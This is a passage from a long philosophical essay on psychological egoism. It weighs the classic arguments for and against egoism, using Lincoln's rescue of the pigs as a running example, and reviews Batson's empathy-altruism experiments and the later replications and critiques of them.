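Thomas Hobbes similarly wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". He reasoned that giving is voluntary and that the object of every voluntary act is the agent's own good. The second premise is itself a statement of egoism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Hobbes and the hedonist Jeremy Bentham mostly assumed their views without argument.

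In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kraut separates three claims people might have in mind. Strong egoism, the version philosophers usually discuss, is the claim that all our ultimate motives are self-interested. The weaker impurity thesis is that altruism is never pure, because a desire for our own good is always among our motives. The no-sacrifice thesis is that we never voluntarily do anything we expect to leave us worse off, which would make everyone like David, the hospital gardener.

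Strong egoism implies the impurity thesis but not the no-sacrifice thesis, though Kraut writes as if it implied both. According to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose only ultimate aim is her own welfare can still fail to do what she thinks would serve it best. For example, a man may pour a fourth whisky purely for his own pleasure, knowing that the hangover will outweigh it.

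Lincoln's answer to his companion asserts strong egoism about a single act. What happened at the slough gives it much less support. Lincoln rescued the pigs, and he expected to feel bad all day if he didn't. That would be true if he wanted only peace of mind, like Clara with her warm glow, if he wanted both peace of mind and the pigs' safety, like Ben, or if he acted only for the animals and his peace of mind was a foreseen benefit, as Anna's pleasure was. So the story is compatible with the impurity thesis but doesn't establish it even for this one act. It also fits the no-sacrifice thesis if peace of mind was worth more to him than clean clothes and a few minutes' delay. A single act could not establish any of the three claims about everyone, so egoists need a general argument.

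### Acting on one's own desires

The most tempting argument starts from a truism:

1. Whenever people act voluntarily, they act on their own desires.
2. People who act on their own desires are trying to satisfy those desires.
3. People who are trying to satisfy their own desires are seeking their own satisfaction.
4. So whenever people act voluntarily, they are seeking something for themselves.

The mistake is in step 3, where "satisfaction" changes its meaning. In step 2, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, but in step 3, satisfaction is a pleasant feeling. Suppose a woman wants an old friend to recover from an operation. If he recovers and she never hears of it, her desire is satisfied, but she gets no pleasant feeling from it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, distinguished "desiring the satisfaction of one's desire"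 from "desiring one's own satisfaction".

Feinberg explains differently what is wrong with the same argument. It is a tautology that my motives are mine, so nothing follows from it about what I want. Whether an act is selfish depends on what its motive aims at, not on whose motive it is, since everyone acts on their own motives. If that were enough to make an act selfish, an unselfish act would need to have no motive at all.

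The first premise is open to doubt, because people often say "I don't want to do this, but I think I ought to." An egoist can reply that thinking one ought to do something is itself a kind of desire. But as Kraut observes, "desire" then means whatever moves a person to act, and the premise becomes the tautology that whatever moves us to act moves us to act.

Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, attacks the premise more directly. The title is the philosopher Martin Hollis's term for the view that an agent's own desires ultimately motivate everything she does, even if some of those desires are for other people's good. Schmid accepts that this view doesn't entail psychological egoism, but he thinks it is false. In his main example, the economist Herbert Gintis is standing outside a conference building, unable to find the button that opens the door. A passer-by presses it for him and leaves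 without waiting for thanks. Schmid thinks that if someone asked her why she did it, she would probably say "Because he couldn't find it", and would not mention any desire of her own.

One could object that her answer only justifies what she did and doesn't explain what moved her. Schmid responds by adding a colleague who is nearer the button, knows how it works, sees that Gintis is stuck and does nothing. The colleague had the same justification for helping, so asking why she helped and he didn't must be asking about motives. Schmid thinks she could still naturally answer that Gintis wanted to get in and her colleague didn't bother to help.

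Schmid also has to explain how pressing the button can be the helper's own action if the desire behind it is someone else's. He distinguishes *intentional autonomy*, which requires that the intention be the agent's own, from *motivational autarky*, which requires that the motivating desire be her own too. He argues that action requires only the first. The helper intends to press the button, and Gintis's desire, which she becomes aware of through empathy, gives her a reason to form that intention. Schmid adds that it is no easier to explain how one's own desires become reasons than how another person's do. In his view, the idea that people should act only on their own desires is a cultural ideal of independence.

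The colleague is a problem for this account. He is aware of the same desire in Gintis but isn't moved by it, so something must distinguish him from the helper. Schmid would attribute the difference to the helper's empathy or her identification with Gintis, and would deny that this is a further desire. Many philosophers use "desire" so broadly that it would count as one. The dispute is partly about that word, and neither answer helps egoists. If Schmid is right, the first premise is false. If he is wrong, the helper acted on a desire of her own, but what she wanted was for Gintis to get through the door.

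### Hunger and the absent parent

A better argument tries to show that what we want, and not merely the wanting, is always our own. Kraut constructs it from ideas in Plato's *Meno* and *Symposium*:

1. What motivates us to act is always a desire.
2. All desires are like hunger.
3. A hungry person wants food only as a means to a feeling of satisfaction.
4. So whatever we do, we do ultimately for a feeling of satisfaction.

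If a man gives a friend a book because he thinks she will like it, he wants her pleasure in the same way that someone who missed lunch wants a sandwich. This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Feinberg would reject the one about hunger. He says that when he is very hungry, he usually wants to eat this steak and these potatoes, and that he eats for the taste only on rare visits to expensive French or Chinese restaurants.

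Kraut grants the point about hunger but denies that all desires resemble it. He describes a parent who wants his young children to prosper as adults, long after his death, and who takes steps that slightly improve their chances. The parent can't be sure that they will prosper, and he won't be alive to enjoy it if they do. So he seems to want their well-being itself, and he can't want it for the sake of any feeling he would have later. If he gives them resources that he needs himself, his act is also a counterexample to the no-sacrifice thesis.

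The egoist's best answer is that a parent who signs a will or buys life insurance benefits immediately because he can stop worrying, whatever happens to his children in forty years. Kraut tries to exclude this by supposing that the parent only hopes his plans will work and so gets little satisfaction from making them. But even a little satisfaction may be enough to motivate him if the plans require little sacrifice, and he may also be avoiding the guilt he would feel if he did nothing.

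To separate the two explanations, suppose the parent must choose between two futures. In the first, his children are well provided for, but he will forget having arranged it and will worry about them until he dies. In the second, they get nothing, but he will happily believe he has provided for them. If he wants only an easy mind, he should choose the second, and many parents surely would not. An egoist could say that he picks the first because the thought of abandoning his children is so painful when he chooses. That is possible, but someone who cares only about his own feelings would be choosing badly if he accepted years of worry to avoid a moment of pain. The egoist therefore has to claim that parents are also extremely short-sighted.

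This doesn't prove that no parent is like that, but it does show that we can't know the second premise just by reflecting on what desire is. Neuroscience also provides some evidence against it. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended hedonism with studies, mostly of rats, which suggested that the brain's centre for motivation is also its centre for pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experiments by Kent Berridge and colleagues gave substantial evidence that a rat's motivation to get something is separable from its pleasure in getting it. If human wanting works the same way, we don't want everything for the sake of pleasure, though we could still want some things for other selfish ends.

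Feinberg thinks he can refute the satisfaction theory without experiments. If people desire only satisfaction, he argues, it must be the satisfaction of some desire, but that desire can only be for satisfaction too, and so on forever. This regress is a real problem for anyone who says that satisfaction is literally the only thing people want. But a careful hedonist says that people *ultimately* want only satisfaction, and that they also want food, company and dry pigs as means to it. Satisfaction can then come from fulfilling those desires, so the regress stops.

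### Simplicity and upbringing

Egoism also attracts people because it is so tidy. It offers one explanation for everything: we return a lost wallet to avoid guilt, thank our hosts to avoid reproach and work hard to please the boss. The argument runs:

1. Egoists explain all behaviour with one kind of ultimate motive, while their opponents need at least two.
2. When two theories explain the facts equally well, we should prefer the simpler one.
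3. So we should prefer egoism.

The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise. Simplicity can at most break a tie between theories, and nobody has shown that there is a tie. Hume complained that the love of simplicity had been "the source of much false reasoning in philosophy", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that egoism may not even be simpler. Egoism posits fewer kinds of ultimate desire but more beliefs. For every kindness, egoists must suppose that the helper believes, perhaps unconsciously, that she will gain by it. They must also explain why someone who doesn't care about a stranger or about honesty would feel guilty for keeping the stranger's wallet.

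The remaining argument comes from the way we bring up children:

1. People learn to care about others only through reward and punishment.
2. If someone learned to do a thing through reward and punishment, she still does it in order to get rewards and avoid punishments.
3. So people care about others only as a means to their own good.

The first premise is probably false. Warneken and Tomasello found in 2007 that children as young as fourteen months will spontaneously help someone who seems to need it, and it is hard to believe they have already learned that helping pays off. The experiment doesn't show what the children ultimately want. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an egoist could say that we are born believing that concern for others will benefit us. But an egoist who says this can no longer use the argument from upbringing.

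The second premise rests on a confusion between where a desire came from and what it is for, as in the earlier case of the donor whose parents praised her for helping. A girl may start the piano because her father pays her for each lesson and still be playing at sixty, long after the payments have stopped. Feinberg accepts that parents probably have to use reward and punishment, but says that moral education succeeds only when it produces people who do the right thing because it is right.

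In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote found a more scientific form of the second premise in the behaviourist psychology of the time. Behaviourists held that a learned desire dies out if you cut off all the basic rewards associated with it, such as food. Slote thought this gave some reason to believe that altruistic desires are always instrumental. Psychologists have since largely abandoned behaviourism. Even if the prediction were correct, it would show only that learned desires need rewards to survive. A friendship may die out if the friends never enjoy each other's company, but it doesn't follow that each wanted the other only as a source of enjoyment.

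### Butler's stone

The objections so far are to arguments for egoism, but Joseph Butler thought he could show that the theory itself was false. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he argued that we could not enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless we already had an appetite for food. He concluded that since pleasure comes from getting what we want, we must want something besides pleasure. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought Butler had refuted egoism so thoroughly that modern readers could find his attack on it unnecessary.

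Feinberg applies the argument to Lincoln, asking why rescuing the pigs would have given him peace of mind if he had not cared about them. A passenger who was indifferent to the pigs would have had a peaceful afternoon without leaving his seat. So Lincoln must already have wanted the pigs to be safe for their own sake, and his relief came from getting what he wanted.

Feinberg makes a similar point with an imaginary man called Jones, whose only desire is to be happy. Jones has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, so he has nothing to be happy about and will almost certainly be miserable. Some people are happy, so Feinberg concludes that they must strongly desire things other than their own happiness.

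The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reject egoism themselves, on evolutionary grounds, but they think that Butler's argument fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their objection as a pair of causal chains about eating. For Lincoln, with each arrow meaning "caused", Butler's chain would be:

desire that the pigs be safe → rescue → peace of mind

An egoist can accept every link and add one at the beginning:

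desire for peace of mind → desire that the pigs be safe → rescue → peace of mind

Butler has shown at most that Lincoln wanted the pigs to be safe, not that he wanted it for its own sake. Egoists never denied that people have instrumental desires for the good of others. We could strengthen Butler's premise so that pleasure always presupposes an *ultimate* desire for the thing that produced it, but no egoist would grant that. The same objection applies to Jones, whose trouble is that he desires only happiness. An egoist can suppose that happy people also want knowledge and friendship, but as means to happiness.

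Lincoln could have been upset about the sow without caring about her, since we can want a disturbance to stop without caring about its source, as when a car alarm keeps us awake. If only the squealing had bothered him, he could have waited for the coach to carry him out of earshot. But he said that he would have been troubled all day, so it was the thought of the animals' plight that disturbed him. An egoist can still compare this to squeamishness. Some people feel faint at the thought of blood, and no desire for anyone's good is behind it. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a squeamish person is usually content to think about something else. But it is coherent, so Feinberg's argument isn't a proof.

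Tilley (2018) rejects two possible replies to Sober on Butler's behalf, but finds that Butler's argument has another use. It blocks a popular inference that because people feel good when they get what they want, they must have been after the good feeling, and so pleasure is the only thing we desire for its own sake. Butler's account explains the good feeling at least as well, since a person who wanted something else for its own sake would also tend to be pleased on getting it. Feinberg borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout its voyage but does not cross the Atlantic in order to burn coal.

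So Lincoln's peace of mind is not evidence that he acted to get it. This makes the story much less persuasive, because his relief was the only proof he offered his companion.

### Can anyone test egoism?

Lincoln's companion might have felt cheated, because by Lincoln's reasoning it was selfish either to leave the pigs in the mud or to pull them out. Feinberg generalises the complaint, arguing that until egoists tell us what they would count as unselfish behaviour, we can't very well know what they mean by calling all behaviour selfish. He adds that we may suspect they have redefined the word to protect their theory from evidence.

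Some egoists define "selfish" as "moved by one's own motives", which makes all voluntary action selfish, including a soldier's death for his friends. No experiment could refute this claim, but it doesn't contradict anything that believers in altruism hold. Anyone who accepts it still has to distinguish people who want only their own good from people who also want someone else's, and will need new words for them. Egoism becomes interesting only when "selfish" has its usual meaning, and then it is no longer true by definition. Egoists can seem unbeatable because they use the broad meaning to defend their claim, then draw cynical conclusions that follow only from the usual one.

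The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the empirical theory against the charge that nobody could refute it. A single ultimate desire for something other than one's own good would make strong egoism false. Such a desire may be hard to detect, but believers in altruism face the same difficulty, since they also have to tell ultimate desires from instrumental ones. A theory may also be true even if we cannot test it.

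Ultimate desires are hard to detect. Hume thought egoism so contrary to appearances that egoists had to prove their case. He asked what interest of her own a mother could be serving if she ruined her health nursing a sick child and then died of grief when the child died. Sober and Wilson reply that we shouldn't take common sense at face value on an empirical question, and psychologists widely agree that people can't reliably report many of their own motives. This weakens Lincoln's testimony as much as that of helpers who say they acted only for others.

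The one argument for egoism that Feinberg considers respectable also rests on widespread self-deception. It says that because we often find that a noble motive was really a wish for admiration or a clear conscience, perhaps it always is. Feinberg sees no logical mistake in this, but says that going from "often" to "always" needs a great deal of evidence, which egoists didn't have when he was writing. Psychologists have since looked for evidence, for example by giving people an easy way to escape the sight of someone's distress and seeing whether they still help.

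A single clear case of ultimate concern for another person would refute strong egoism but not the impurity thesis, since some selfish motive might always be present as well. Kraut considers the impurity thesis the hardest of the three claims to refute, because so much of what moves us is hidden. But he notes that we also can't easily refute the opposite claim, that whenever we act for our own good, a hidden part of our motive is concern for somebody else. Hardly anyone believes that claim, so the difficulty of disproving the impurity thesis is a poor reason to accept it.

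Kraut sees no reason to expect people to be as uniform as the no-sacrifice thesis implies. It seems more likely that some people never act for others, some do so only when it requires no sacrifice, and many will give up at least a little.

### What would have to be true of Lincoln

If Lincoln was right about himself, he wanted peace of mind for its own sake and wanted the pigs out of the mud only because he believed that would bring him peace of mind. The definition of an instrumental desire that Brunero quotes from Sober and Wilson makes the same restriction with the word "solely". If Lincoln also cared about the pigs for their own sake, even slightly, then the rescue was not the essence of selfishness, however much he wanted peace of mind.

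If Lincoln wanted only peace of mind, any equally good route to it would have suited him equally well. Suppose Baker had carried a harmless drug that would make Lincoln forget the sow within a minute. Lincoln could have taken it and would have had no reason to climb down into the mud. The same is true if the driver could have falsely convinced him that a farmer was already on his way. If Lincoln would have thought these offers inadequate because the pigs would still drown, then he probably wanted something for the pigs. This test isn't conclusive, since an egoist can say that he would have refused the drug to avoid a moment's shame at taking it. The egoist gave the same kind of reply about the parent, and it needs independent evidence here too.

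McClure's version fits the selfish reading better than the coach story does. In it, Lincoln sees the pig, weighs its life against his new clothes and rides away, turning back only after two miles because he can't get the pig off his mind. He seems to have first tried to ease his mind without risking his clothes. But the two miles may also have given him time to realize that the pig mattered more to him than his clothes did. Even in this version, he first thought his motive was benevolence and talked himself out of it later. If he did so because he noticed that he felt better after helping the pig, he made the mistake that Butler's argument exposes.

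## Taking shocks for Elaine

Lincoln said the thought of the sow would have troubled him all day if he had stayed in the coach. But people can often stop feeling upset about someone's suffering by leaving. In 1981 the social psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this fact to test why people help. They had students watch a stranger receive electric shocks, and then gave them the chance to take her place.

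Batson defends the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which Batson and Shaw (1991) state in *Evidence for Altruism* as the claim that empathy for someone produces motivation whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person, not oneself. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling alarmed, anxious or upset oneself.

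Egoists can accept that empathy makes people more likely to help. They can say that empathy is unpleasant, and that people help to make the feeling stop. Psychologists call this the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis, and it is more or less what Lincoln said about himself.

### The experiment

Doris and colleagues describe the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each student watched what she took to be live closed-circuit television of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving shocks at random intervals. The experimenter asked her to form an impression of how Elaine performed under unpleasant conditions. Elaine was actually working with the experimenters, and the broadcast was a recording. On it, Elaine clearly found the shocks very uncomfortable. After the second trial, she told Martha, the assistant giving the shocks, that a childhood trauma had left her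 unusually sensitive even to mild ones. Martha suggested that the student watching might take Elaine's place, and the experimenter asked the student if she would.

The experimenters varied empathy by giving each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half the students saw answers much like their own from a screening session several weeks before, and the other half saw very different ones. Earlier research suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them. The experimenters also varied how easily the students could escape. They told some that if they refused they would have to watch eight more trials, and others that they could leave.

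A student whose only ultimate aim is to stop feeling upset should leave if she can, and take the shocks only if watching eight more trials would be worse. If empathy has given a student an ultimate desire for Elaine's relief, leaving won't satisfy it, and she should help whether or not she is free to go. A student with little empathy may still feel personal distress, so both hypotheses predict that she will help mainly when she can't leave. Forty-four women took part, eleven in each condition.

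| Condition | Prediction if people help to end their own distress | Prediction of the empathy-altruism hypothesis | Agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy escape, low empathy | Little help | Little help | 18% |
| Easy escape, high empathy | Little help | Much help | 91% |
| Difficult escape, low empathy | Much help | Much help | 64% |
| Difficult escape, high empathy | Much help | Much help | 82% |

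The hypotheses' predictions differ only for the students who felt empathy for Elaine and were free to leave. Ten of those eleven offered to take the shocks, compared with two of the eleven who were free to leave but had little in common with her. The other three conditions matter mainly as a check that the set-up worked. For example, the low-empathy students tended to leave when they could, so leaving was a real temptation.

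Eleven people per group is very few, but the difference between two and ten is large. Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments with a different kind of need and a different way of making escape easy.

In a 1983 experiment, Batson and colleagues tried to break the pattern by telling students that the shocks they would have to take over were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". This time even people who reported a good deal of empathy followed the egoist pattern, helping much less when they could leave. The researchers had expected this, because fear of pain can outweigh a sincere desire to help.

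That is reasonable, since a parent who won't walk through fire for a neighbour's child may still care about the child. But it makes the hypothesis consistent with either result when helping is very painful. The experiments with milder shocks are the real test, because their results could have contradicted the hypothesis.

### Helping in secret

Someone might take the shocks even when free to leave because she fears what people will think of her if she doesn't. An egoist can explain why empathy matters by adding that people expect more disapproval for ignoring someone they feel empathy for. Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 by letting some participants refuse in secret.

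Participants read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how Janet felt, and others to stay objective and focus on how she got her message across. Participants then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships, which would mean meeting Janet. The experimenters measured how much time each person offered to spend with her over the next month.

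In the secret condition, the notes arrived in a sealed envelope, and the experimenters told participants that nobody else would read them. Participants reported their feelings anonymously and sent back their answers sealed. If they refused, Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. In the public condition, the experimenter would read the notes, and both he and Janet would know if a participant refused.

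According to Doris and colleagues, high empathy led to more help in both conditions. If empathic people had helped only to avoid looking bad, secrecy should have removed the difference. A second experiment, which measured empathy instead of trying to create it, gave similar results.

However, the offer to Janet is less clearly a sacrifice than the offer to Elaine. A student who has just imagined Janet's feelings may find her more interesting, and may want a new friend herself. Secrecy does not rule that out.

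### Larger and later studies

Most of these experiments had few participants, and psychologists have since found that many well-known results from small samples don't hold up. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues published a study of 680 people online. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data. Doris and colleagues quote its conclusion that the findings were "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping. The study replicated the finding that people who feel more empathy help more. Egoists accept this finding too, and disagree only about the reason for it.

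In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) later did test a reason for helping. They repeated the experiment about the lonely student with 280 undergraduates, again with a preregistered plan. The instructions and the secrecy mostly had the expected effects on what participants reported thinking and feeling, but neither significantly changed how much they helped. People who felt more empathy did help more. The researchers call this a partially successful replication.

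The successful part is weaker evidence than the original result because it shows only that empathic people help more, and something else, such as a generally warm temperament, might explain both the empathy and the helping. Empathy is the likely cause when experimenters raise it in a randomly chosen half of the participants and that half helps more. The finding that secrecy changed nothing is also hard to interpret. The empathy-altruism hypothesis predicts that secrecy won't stop empathic people from helping, but a manipulation too weak to matter would give the same result.

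The perspective-taking instructions may be part of the problem. A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues found that asking people to take someone's perspective doesn't reliably increase their empathic concern compared with giving them no instructions. In the older experiments, the instruction to stay objective may have produced much of the difference by suppressing concern that people would otherwise have felt.

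*Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) asked people to take the perspective of someone they were about to share money with, and found no effect on how much they gave. But the recipient in such a game need not be suffering, so there may be little for empathy to respond to.

These larger studies make it fairly safe to say that empathy and helping go together. They provide much less support for the claim that empathic people help even when they could easily leave, which still rests mainly on the older, smaller experiments.

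### Leaving the room and keeping the thought

Batson's argument assumes that students who left would soon stop feeling bad about Elaine, and knew it. That may be true of students who felt little for her. But if you left your mother in distress, you would hardly expect to forget about her once you were outside. Students with high empathy may likewise have expected to keep thinking about Elaine after they went home. Helping would then have been their only way to feel better, whether or not they could leave the room, and egoism would predict what Batson found.

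Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to escape psychologically as well as physically. Empathy still went with helping when people believed psychological escape was fairly easy. The experiment resembles offering Lincoln a drug to make him forget the sow, except that real people made the choice. Doris and colleagues conclude that, in situations like Batson's, expecting to be haunted by the victim doesn't play a significant part in why empathic people help.

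This is probably the best single answer to Lincoln's account of himself. It depends on whether participants believed what the experimenters led them to expect about their own future thoughts, and people who are already upset may be slow to believe it.

### Feeling at one with the victim

Perhaps empathy makes people feel less separate from the person they help. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed that this sense of "oneness", not empathic concern, leads to helping. In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much they would help, with options ranging from doing nothing, to giving the person an apartment guide, to letting the person live with them rent-free.

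The students rated their empathic concern and their oneness with the person. For oneness, they picked one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and said how much they would use the word "we" to describe the two of them. Helping had a correlation of 0.45 with empathic concern and 0.76 with oneness. When Cialdini and colleagues controlled for oneness, empathic concern no longer significantly predicted helping. Oneness still predicted helping when they controlled for empathic concern.

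Cialdini and colleagues found the same pattern among 74 students who imagined that the person had died and left two children without a home. A third study of 263 students added the trivial problem of needing to make a phone call, and the pattern held even for those who thought about a near stranger. They call the motive "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, because they think that when self and other merge, the contrast between selfishness and selflessness loses its meaning.

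Batson and colleagues replied the same year, pointing out several problems with the methods and running two experiments that avoided them and showed a clear role for empathy. The students in the original studies also only imagined helping, and they rated their empathy after saying what they would do. Cialdini and colleagues answer that their studies otherwise reproduced the usual findings about empathy, which suggests that the imaginary setting does not fully explain their results.

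A more basic problem with the circles is that they don't show whether someone thinks she and another person are the same person. Someone who picks two heavily overlapping circles for herself and her sister probably means that they are close or alike. Doris and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sophia, who at 30 saves money for herself at 70. The two Sophias may have little in common, but she is looking after herself because they are one person. Helping Elaine would be self-interested in this way only if a student thought that she and Elaine were one person, which is different from thinking that they share many hobbies.

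The philosopher Joshua May (2011), in *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging*, argues that the merging explanation fails even if all of Cialdini's data are sound. A helper who believes that she exists in two bodies is close to delusional, he says, and we have no reason to think that empathy has this effect. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that the merging is conceptual and not physical.

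If instead the helper has only a blurred idea of who is who, her behavior is hard to explain. To take Elaine's place, she has to think of Elaine as someone else, sitting in another room with electrodes on. If this thought of another person is also part of what she ultimately wants, then she wants, at least in part, somebody else's good, and an egoist can't allow even that. May also considers whether the helper merely sees some of her own qualities in Elaine. But wanting to help someone like me isn't the same as wanting to help myself.

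Batson responds to the idea in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), writing that we "do not simply feel for ourselves in the other". He says that we can feel empathic concern even for people unlike us, as long as we value their welfare. This seems slightly at odds with the Elaine experiment, which relied on similarity to produce empathy. The two are compatible if learning that Elaine shared their interests led students to care more about what happened to her.

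### Guilt and warm feelings

A student deciding whether to take Elaine's shocks may expect to feel guilty if she refuses and pleased with herself if she helps. Sober and Wilson think that Batson's experiments can't refute egoism because egoists can always explain the results by such internal rewards. Brunero (2002) reports in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* that Sober and Wilson compare people who help for these feelings to a heroin addict who can get his drug only by helping others. Nobody would call the addict an altruist, and they think the same is true if the drug is a warm feeling.

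Batson responded by testing the rewards one by one. In experiments on guilt published in 1988, his group gave some participants a good excuse for refusing, reasoning that people who help only to avoid guilt should take it. Those who felt a lot of empathy tended to help anyway. Other experiments dealt with sadness and with the pleasure of seeing someone's troubles end. May concludes that the results seem to rule out every plausible egoistic explanation Batson considered. He also mentions some evidence that empathic people do not mind whether they or somebody else helps, which we would not expect if they wanted to feel proud.

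Cialdini and colleagues object to this approach because an experiment that removes guilt does not remove every other selfish motive, and different motives may operate in different situations. Perhaps the students helped Elaine because they wanted to avoid guilt, while participants in the guilt experiment helped because they wanted to cheer themselves up. Combining the results of the separate experiments cannot rule this out.

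But an egoist who says this has to suppose that whenever experimenters remove one selfish motive, another replaces it, and that this happens mostly in people who feel empathy. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, whom May quotes, compares such explanations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the earth at the centre by making the orbits of the planets more and more complicated. That is a good reason to prefer Batson's explanation, though a single experiment that removed several selfish motives at once would provide a better one.

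Finding that helpers feel good would not be enough to show that they help in order to feel good. Kang, Mesquiti and colleagues (2025) found in *Empathy and helping* that empathic concern was linked to people's tendency to help partly through positive feelings in response to another's suffering. Such feelings may well encourage people to help without being their goal, as Butler's argument about appetite allows.

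Sober and Wilson also offer subtler explanations. In a second paper, *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, May (2011) argues that one of the strongest isn't egoistic. He looks at desires that concern both oneself and someone else. Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it. Nate sees a woman trapped under a car and wants, for its own sake, that *he* should help her. Both desires involve two people, but only Milhouse's is selfish.

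May classifies a desire by who must benefit for it to be satisfied, and he calls anyone who must benefit an *essential beneficiary*. The trapped woman is one, but Lisa isn't. By the same test, the earlier example of wanting to be the one to end a friend's suffering is altruistic, even if a little vanity is involved, because the desire can't be satisfied unless the friend is better off.

May rejects a modified version of the idea that people help to relieve their own sadness. On this version, a student who is sad about Elaine wants to feel better as a result of Elaine being better off, so a funny film would not console her. If she wants this for its own sake, Elaine is an essential beneficiary and egoism is false. An egoist can reply that the student wants only to feel better, and that Elaine's recovery is a means to that. But then false news that Elaine was fine should console her just as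 well, and the egoist's explanation is again testable.

### A God who sees the envelope

Doris and colleagues describe an egoistic explanation that they think nobody has explored systematically. Many people believe that God or another supernatural being knows what they do and think, and may punish or reward them for it, in this life or after it. If they also believe that they are more likely to be punished for ignoring someone who arouses their empathy, they have a selfish reason to help Janet even when a sealed envelope would hide a refusal from her and the professor. They have the same reason to help Elaine when they are free to leave.

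The second belief is the doubtful one. A God who cared about Janet's loneliness would presumably care just as much when the experimenter had told the reader to stay objective. Believers might take their own empathy as a sign of what God wants from them, but that claim would need evidence.

It should be possible to test whether fear of God explains the results. If it does, empathy should make little difference to helping among people who are confident that there is no God. The untested hypothesis leaves a gap in Batson's case, but it gives us little reason to think that egoism is true.

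### Principles, norms and habits

Ruling out every selfish motive would not show that anyone helped out of concern for Elaine. A student might take the shocks because she thinks it unfair that someone with a childhood trauma should have to take them. If fairness is what she ultimately wants, she is neither an egoist nor an altruist. Batson calls this *principlism*, motivation whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle. He wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence either way on whether people are ever motivated like this.

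Doris and colleagues think the problem is larger than Batson supposed, because people follow many rules that nobody would call moral principles. Every culture has norms about whom to help and when, and some researchers believe people come to want to follow these norms as an end in itself. A student might take the shocks simply to follow a norm against refusing a fellow student who needs a favour. Doris and colleagues say defenders of altruism have not even begun to rule out explanations of this kind.

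A general norm of helping people in pain can't explain why students helped Elaine more when she resembled them, because it would apply equally whatever her hobbies were. To explain this, a norm would have to favour people like oneself. Such norms exist, but they fit the Janet experiment less well, since there the victim was the same for everybody and only the reading instructions changed. An advocate of norms could say that imagining Janet's feelings reminded people of a rule they already accepted.

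People who believe in a principle may also care about those it protects. McCauley and colleagues found evidence that people who endorse the "principle of care" (roughly, that one should help those in need) help needy strangers out of genuine concern for them. People who make a point of displaying their moral character seemed to help in order to avoid disapproval.

Some help may not come from an ultimate desire. In 2015 Gęsiarz and Crockett argued that, besides goal-directed choice, people have a habitual system, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, and a Pavlovian system, which produces responses that benefited their ancestors. Someone whose parents rewarded her for helping might keep helping when she expects no reward and has no aim in mind. If all helping were either selfish or automatic, egoism and altruism would both be false. An offer to take electric shocks is hardly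 a habit, but agreeing when someone in authority asks a favour could be.

Toddlers may help in a similar way. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiments, eighteen-month-olds crossed a room unprompted to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even when they had to leave a new toy. Some evidence suggests that rewarding children for such help makes them less keen to help. Doris and colleagues caution that these studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's do, though children this young probably aren't yet managing their reputations.

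Batson, replying to a reader on the National Humanities Center website (2009), said that much of the helping by children and nonhuman primates probably doesn't come from empathy. He thought this helping might not be altruistic, or might be altruistic but have another source. His hypothesis is only that empathy is one source of altruism.

### Could any experiment verify altruism?

A sceptic may think the project is hopeless because nobody can observe whether a desire is ultimate. Whatever people do in a laboratory, we can imagine a selfish desire that would have led them to do it.

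Brunero originally devised an extreme example to challenge Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument from parental care. He imagines a motive that leads a person to do exactly what an altruistic motive would, but exists only because having it brings her internal rewards. Since the two motives produce the same behaviour by definition, no behavioural experiment could tell them apart.

He answers that this hidden motive needn't be egoistic. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes that his health will make her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and wanting it gives him a warm feeling. Alice treats her father's health as a means to something else, but Barry doesn't, since he may never have noticed the connection between his desire and the feeling, and it plays no part in his reasoning. The heroin addict is like Alice, because he helps people only as a way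 to get heroin. So we can't draw any conclusion about Barry from the example of the addict.

This seems the right way to divide the cases, and it makes the sceptic's position much weaker. If a helper acts because she believes helping will bring her a reward, experimenters can try to change that belief and see whether she stops. If she has no such belief, the reward may explain why her desire to help persists, but it isn't what she wants. On the standard account, that desire is then ultimate.

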